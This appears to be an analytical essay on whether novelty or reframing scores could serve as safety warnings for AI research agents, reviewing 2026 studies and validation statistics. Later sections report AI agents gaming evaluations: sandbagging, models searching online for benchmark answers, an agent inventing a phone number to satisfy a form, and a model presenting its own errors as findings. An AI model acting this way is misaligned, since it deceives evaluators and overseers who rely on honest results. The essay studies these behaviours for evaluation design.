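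*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The trial fixed the research question completely. The only goal was a shorter running time, so participants were not rewarded for questioning whether the program was worth running.

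Some safety research has the same form. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This work is valuable, but people had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it.

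In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked how often such work involves a new method. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Each task came with an automatic scorer and a working but poor program to improve. Each model tried each task three times, and model judges examined its best attempt at each. Only 3 of the 252 best attempts counted as novel approaches, and the strongest solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques.

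The seven models' average task scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.74 out of 1. At least four of the models produced no novel solutions, so a count of novel solutions could not have predicted this ranking. The tasks rewarded better scores rather than new methods, so the agents may not have needed to invent any.

Li and colleagues also report a score called Solution Framing, which is high when an agent reaches a good result early. Despite its name, the score has little to do with reframing. A building manager who spent a week finding out why the tenants were complaining would score badly compared with one who fitted the best motor on the first day.

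### Going back to the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let AI agents choose their own methods. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

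Apart from one software bug, the agents handled all the engineering themselves. Both papers were clear rejections.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The personas paper got its highest score for originality, so even an expert can rate failed research fairly high on originality. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens.

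The agents began well, with hypotheses similar to the authors' first ideas. They tested the most ambitious ones first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents' AI reviewers then rejected every draft, through about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the premise of their data or methods.

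This gave reviewers less to object to but left the research question unanswered. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, because the agents reported their results honestly, but some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The collaborators disagree about whether the failures show a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions. An agent that ran better experiments might not have abandoned the ambitious hypotheses, so more careful experimenting alone could make an agent look more creative.

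*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) similarly criticizes coding agents for responding to a failed test by revising their plan without reconsidering the task. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents start with varied ideas but later settle into adjusting settings and combining models. They also misjudge their own originality. Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, although it is a long-established way of shrinking the steps a model takes in training. Evaluators should therefore not rely on an agent's own claims of novelty.

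People can push agents to look beyond the approaches they have already tried. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes chip-design research in which participants set a demanding goal without specifying how to reach it. Some told the agents, "Previously explored approaches cannot reach the final goal". An agent that then finds a new approach shows some ability, but a person decided to abandon the old ones.

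The 100 research tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) require the agent to name at least one other way it could have framed the question and explain why it rejected that framing. The agent's answers give evaluators a useful record, although an agent could name an alternative without seriously considering it. Running the same tasks with and without this requirement would show how often agents look for another framing unprompted.

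### Choosing questions and judging results

There is less evidence about choosing questions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) says that people are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". This is an expert's assessment rather than a measurement. King's team built Adam, a robot that discovered new facts about yeast genes by forming hypotheses and testing them in a laboratory. According to King, making a machine change its own representational language is an unresolved problem that goes back to programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

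The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

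Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of the tests in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgement in a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Mistakes often produce surprising results, so a measure of surprise could reward them.

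*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 percentage points. The best model was therefore less than two standard errors above chance, and picking the best of several models biases the result upward. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

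The experts may all be wrong, like the panel of lift engineers, but an agent that can't recognise a promising proposal probably couldn't identify which of its own reframings are worth pursuing.

The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study did better in one respect, finding many of the same flaws as the human experts. But they listed serious flaws among minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both papers were bad, so the study also can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

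### Ratings before and after the work

Researchers often rate the novelty of ideas that nobody has tried. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had specialists in language technology rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. Proposals from a language-model system averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, while those from human experts averaged 4.84.

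Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed this up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned proposals, some written by people and some by the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, on novelty and other criteria, and the model's lead disappeared.

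Running an experiment doesn't change how far an idea is from earlier work, so the fall in novelty ratings needs another explanation. One is that a proposal can be vague about its hardest step. For example, a proposal to "rethink the experience of waiting" may sound original, but the finished project may just be a notice in the lobby. Reviewers may also rate novelty lower because the results disappointed them.

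Ratings can also fall because of how someone chose the ideas. Suppose ratings average m, an idea gets a rating of x, and r is the correlation between two independent ratings of the same ideas. Its expected second rating is then roughly

m + r(x − m)

If m is 5, x is 8 and r is 0.5, the second rating will average 6.5, even if the work goes well. A developer who generates thousands of ideas and tries only the highest-rated should expect a similar drop in ratings.

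Newer systems have scored higher than these early ones, but their ideas do not necessarily reframe anything. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) describe GoAI, which follows links between papers to combine their ideas. It scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for a model with an ordinary prompt. They class this as combinational creativity, and conclude that transformational creativity is "still elusive" in the systems they surveyed. However, they classified each method by what it seemed likely to produce, and did not test whether its ideas change any assumptions.

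### Borrowed ideas

A novelty rating also depends on what the judge has read. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to compare 50 research documents written by language models with existing work. The experts found that 24% paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the original authors confirmed these cases. Automatic plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch this kind of copying.

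The experts in this study were looking for borrowed ideas, which someone who only rates novelty may miss, especially if the model has renamed the method. Suppose a borrowed idea deserves a 2 for novelty but gets a 6 because the judge doesn't know the source. If this happened with 24% of ideas, it would raise the average by 0.96 points, more than the 0.8-point lead that Si and colleagues found for the model. People borrow ideas too, so a fair comparison would need to check both groups for borrowing.

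Judges who know the subject well can catch some of this. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the expert who graded the paper on tables described one contribution as "exactly Guillory et al.", an earlier work. The agent's own reviewer had also called the methods "off-the-shelf", so a model might help catch it too.

An idea with an earlier source is not historically new, but an agent may still have used it to reframe a problem. For example, an agent asked to address complaints about a slow lift might propose installing mirrors, an idea it took from a paper about hotel queues. It has still dropped the assumption that the remedy must change the lift. An evaluator should record the borrowing and the dropped assumption separately.

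### How much research needs reframing

Much of AI research may not need reframing. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports interviews from 2024 in which researchers' descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses was quick compared with implementing them. From some accounts, Epoch AI inferred that agents able to pass engineering tests might take over half of researchers' current hours. A novelty score could completely miss this kind of automation.

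The opposite view is that agents are still held back mainly by their inability to reframe a problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports an early answer of "No" from a test called InnovationEval. If agents can do the engineering but can't recover from a badly posed question, a sign that they were starting to recover would be very informative.

Both views could be right at different times. Suppose posing questions takes a fraction f of a researcher's time, and agents make everything else k times faster. The overall speed-up is

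1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If posing questions takes 10% of research time (f = 0.1) and everything else becomes 10 times faster (k = 10), research goes 5.3 times faster overall, and posing questions then takes 53% of the time. Even if everything else became instantaneous, research would go at most 10 times faster unless posing questions also sped up. A novelty signal would therefore not detect most of the early acceleration, but it could become important later.

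Nobody knows the real value of f. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast automated AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a starting point. It divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each, from 0 to 5. Evaluators could also mark which tasks allow the worker to change the question.

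Agents can sometimes run many experiments instead of reframing a problem, contrary to another of the formula's assumptions. As agents make experiments easier to run, a new representation saves less effort. For a fixed goal such as a shorter running time, an agent may do well by trying thousands of small changes. But more searching doesn't help if the question itself is wrong. To test for reframing, evaluators should therefore choose research questions that an agent can't answer by searching harder under its original assumptions.

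## Checking whether a score works as a warning

A research question that resists brute-force searching would make a better test of reframing, but an evaluator would still have to show that a high score on it means trouble. A score deserves a place in a safety evaluation only if it predicts something worth worrying about that evaluators could not already predict. Checking this takes seven steps:

1. Name the later behaviour that the score should predict.
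2. Fix the reference set, tasks and scoring rules before testing any model.
3. Include control answers whose proper scores are obvious.
4. Remove general capability.
5. Test the score on models that nobody used to build it.
6. Set a threshold.
7. Repeat the check as models improve.

### What the score should predict

The outcome used to test the score has to be something an observer can record. For example, an evaluator could give an agent a long project whose brief contains a false assumption, and record whether the agent drops the assumption without a hint. The person recording this should not know the agent's novelty score. How often a model games its tasks would be a worse outcome to use, because developers can train a model to do this less without changing what it can find.

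Success on another creativity test would also be a poor choice. Schapiro and colleagues note that people's scores on the DAT, a word test, correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with their scores for thinking of unusual uses for objects, and that those scores correlate at only about 0.2 with creative achievements. If the two correlations are 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation between DAT scores and achievements could be anywhere from −0.82 to 0.98.

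Research projects provide more realistic outcomes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) contains 15 open problems. In each, a scientist proposes a follow-up to an earlier paper and sets the conditions for success. An agent receives the paper with its code and data, and submits a new paper with its own code and logs. Automated judges answer one list of questions about the research direction and another about integrity. Grading integrity separately would help to distinguish a legitimate solution from one that games the success conditions. But the scientist has already chosen the direction, so an agent that found a better question might lose marks.

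Kirgis and colleagues leave the agents more room to change the question, but the researchers who grade the agents' papers may prefer their own approach.

### Fixing the choices and adding controls

An evaluator who chooses the scoring rules after seeing the results can easily find a version that seems to work. If someone tries 20 independent versions of a useless score, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Before testing starts, the evaluator should record the reference set, the tasks, the fixed requirements of each task, the number of attempts and the judges' instructions.

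Controls show whether the score responds to the right things. For the slow-lift problem, they might look like this.

| Control | What a good score should do | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Stay low | It rewards noise |
| The mirrors idea in different words | Stay the same | It measures wording |
| Closed complaints desk | Stay low, with a separate flag for gaming | It ignores the purpose of the task |
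| Mirrors, when the complaint is that the doors jam | Stay low | It rewards a memorised trick |
| Ten times as many attempts | Stay about the same | It rewards persistence |

Controlling for the number of attempts matters because many scores use a model's best answer, and more attempts make a rare good answer more likely to appear. Two evaluators who allow different numbers of attempts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

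### Removing general capability

Stronger models do better at most things, including many creativity tests. The formula for specificity shows how much a score adds once this is taken out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

- the novelty score correlates at 0.6 with the outcome (v);
- the novelty score correlates at 0.7 with general capability (a);
- general capability correlates at 0.8 with the outcome (R).

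Then

specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²) = (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.04 / 0.6 ≈ 0.07

This score explains less than 1% of the variation that capability leaves unexplained, despite its high validity of 0.6. A score with the same validity but a correlation of only 0.3 with capability would have a specificity of (0.6 − 0.24) / 0.6 = 0.6 and would be well worth using.

This step can also remove some real creativity, as *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) points out, so evaluators should report validity and specificity together. A score with high validity and low specificity still works as a warning, but it adds little to the warning that existing exams already provide.

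A more specific score seems possible in principle. *AGC-Bench* (2026) combines 67 creativity benchmarks and uses factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain many scores. It found a single verbal-creativity factor that was related to knowledge and reasoning but separable from them. However, it lists transformational creativity among the aspects that are still harder to assess.

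### Testing on other models

The evaluator should next test whether the score predicts the outcome for models that were not used to design it. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so the evaluator should set aside whole families rather than a random selection. These should include the newest generation, since a warning is mainly useful for future models.

There may be too few models to do this well. With 20 to 22 models, Schapiro and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more. A standard approximation for the number of models needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r is

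n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

The formula gives a requirement of about 85 models for a correlation of 0.3 and about 1,600 for the 0.07 in the invented example. The real requirement is higher because the formula treats models as independent, and two versions of Claude are not. Testing many training snapshots of one model would add data points but little independent evidence.

### Setting a threshold

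An evaluator can't tell from a correlation what to do about a particular model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of models have the capacity to reframe. The score flags 80% of those models and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capacity | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Lacks the capacity | 95 | 855 | 950 |
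| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged models, 40 (about 30%) have the capacity. Most of the flags are false alarms because models without the capacity are much more common. A flag is still informative, since it raises the probability that a model has the capacity from 5% to about 30%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to 1.2%.

Whether this is good enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a capable model is L times as bad as investigating a harmless one, it makes sense to investigate a model whenever the probability that it is capable is above 1/(L + 1). If L is 20, the cutoff is 4.8%, so the evaluator should investigate the flagged models and leave the others. If L is 100, the cutoff is just under 1%, so the evaluator should investigate every model, whatever its score.

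Anthropic has set thresholds in advance for ratings by human experts. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, experts rated from 0 to 4 how much the model would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic decided that a median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal for known weapons. For novel weapons, the signal would be a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three. The median was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

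A flag that is right 30% of the time does not justify stopping a release, but it could justify a closer look. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the highest thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them. It notes that Anthropic had already introduced protective measures for a model it judged to be below its threshold for novel weapons.

The meaning of a flag also changes as models improve. If half of all models had the capacity and the score's error rates stayed the same, 89% of flagged models would have it. The error rates may also change, as newer models' ordinary answers differ more from a reference set written for older models. The score therefore needs to be checked again for each new generation of models.

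### Ways to get a misleading score

Developers usually want high test scores, but they would have a reason to want a low novelty score if a high one could delay a release. They could train a model to give conventional answers to anything resembling the test, which might not affect its ability to reframe other problems. A company selling a research assistant might instead train its model to sound original. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Keeping the tasks out of training and replacing them regularly would reduce the problem.

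Weak prompting can unintentionally hide a model's ability. Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, despite encouragement to use it. An evaluator should try several prompts, tools and budgets, and report both the best result and the average.

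A model may also deliberately underperform, because its training discourages certain answers or because it recognises a test. In the simplest case, it refuses to answer. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Claude Mythos 5.1's scores on some biology tests, so it used an earlier version without the usual safeguards to get several of the results. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Large, unexplained gaps between scores on tests of the same ability are a reason to investigate.

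In their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent about the evaluation. They argue that success shows ability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested. The same isn't true of failure, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Contamination can raise scores. Kapoor et al. (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, inspected agents' logs and found that some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Novelty scores can also become contaminated over time. If someone publishes a clever new remedy for slow lifts, later models can copy it, and their answers will still look new compared with a reference set from before its publication. Updating the set solves this but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. An evaluator could report scores against both the original and updated sets.

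### Reading a few long tasks closely

Automatic scores work best with many short tasks, but a reframing might happen only once in a long project. Kapoor and colleagues argue for open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People read the agent's logs closely and can help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

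The logs recorded two behaviors that the result alone would not have shown. While waiting, and without being asked, the agent handed the checks to other agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. It also invented a phone number when Apple's form required one. The cheaper checks were a better way of pursuing the same goal, but the invented number satisfied the form while defeating its purpose.

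A trial of reframing could give an agent a real project with a brief based on a mistaken assumption, and a client who answers questions. Readers of the log could see when the agent dropped the assumption, whether anyone had given it a hint, and whether it consulted the client before changing the goal.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations can't rank models cleanly, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than results vary between agents. The evaluations are also hard to reproduce, and a reader can miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Failure in a small trial is especially weak evidence that an agent lacks a capability. If an agent fails two independent attempts, the result is still consistent with a success rate as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level.

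Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating exactly which ability a trial is meant to measure, doing practice runs, monitoring the agent in real time, recording every human intervention, and publishing the logs and costs. They think such trials should supplement benchmarks, not replace them.

An automatic score could screen every model, and experts could run open-world evaluations on those it flags. They should also test a random sample of the unflagged models to estimate how many capable models the score misses.

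### What safety frameworks measure

AI companies mostly define dangerous capabilities by the harm that could follow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. Meta bases the thresholds in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* on how much a model would contribute to specific threat scenarios. According to an outside summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, Google DeepMind identifies foreseeable routes to severe harm and the minimum capabilities each would require. The Decoder reports that novelty is one of OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which capabilities matter, but the criterion refers to new kinds of harm rather than new ideas from the model.

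Anthropic comes closest to assessing novelty directly. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. The company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not, partly because of its "weak novel ideation". Expert and non-expert testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design, whatever the prompt. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders gave an innovation score to teams of biologists who used the model, so the score reflected the biologists' work as well as the model's.

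Anthropic's 2025 safety evaluations for Claude Opus 4 included an automated test called "Creative biology". The company dropped it for Mythos Preview, explaining that its testing by experts had superseded it. Those experts noticed that Mythos Preview tended to elaborate on flawed ideas instead of questioning the assumptions behind them, which is close to a failure to reframe. Expert testing is expensive, however, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how heavily Anthropic's later decision depended on it.

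Such judgements can also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. This is a good reason not to rely on a judgement about the previous version, though it doesn't show that the new models can reframe a problem or design a weapon.

For automated research, Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI progress and whether a model could replace its researchers. Answering these questions doesn't require a measure of novelty. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, discusses leading indicators that could give early warning of new capabilities. A validated novelty score could be one such indicator.

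Government bodies also measure other things. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The OECD rates AI creativity on a five-level scale, but as a trial indicator of progress towards human abilities rather than a safety test. Its published ratings describe AI systems as of November 2024.

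A search found no company framework or government institute that uses a novelty or reframing score as a safety warning, although some may have unpublished tests.
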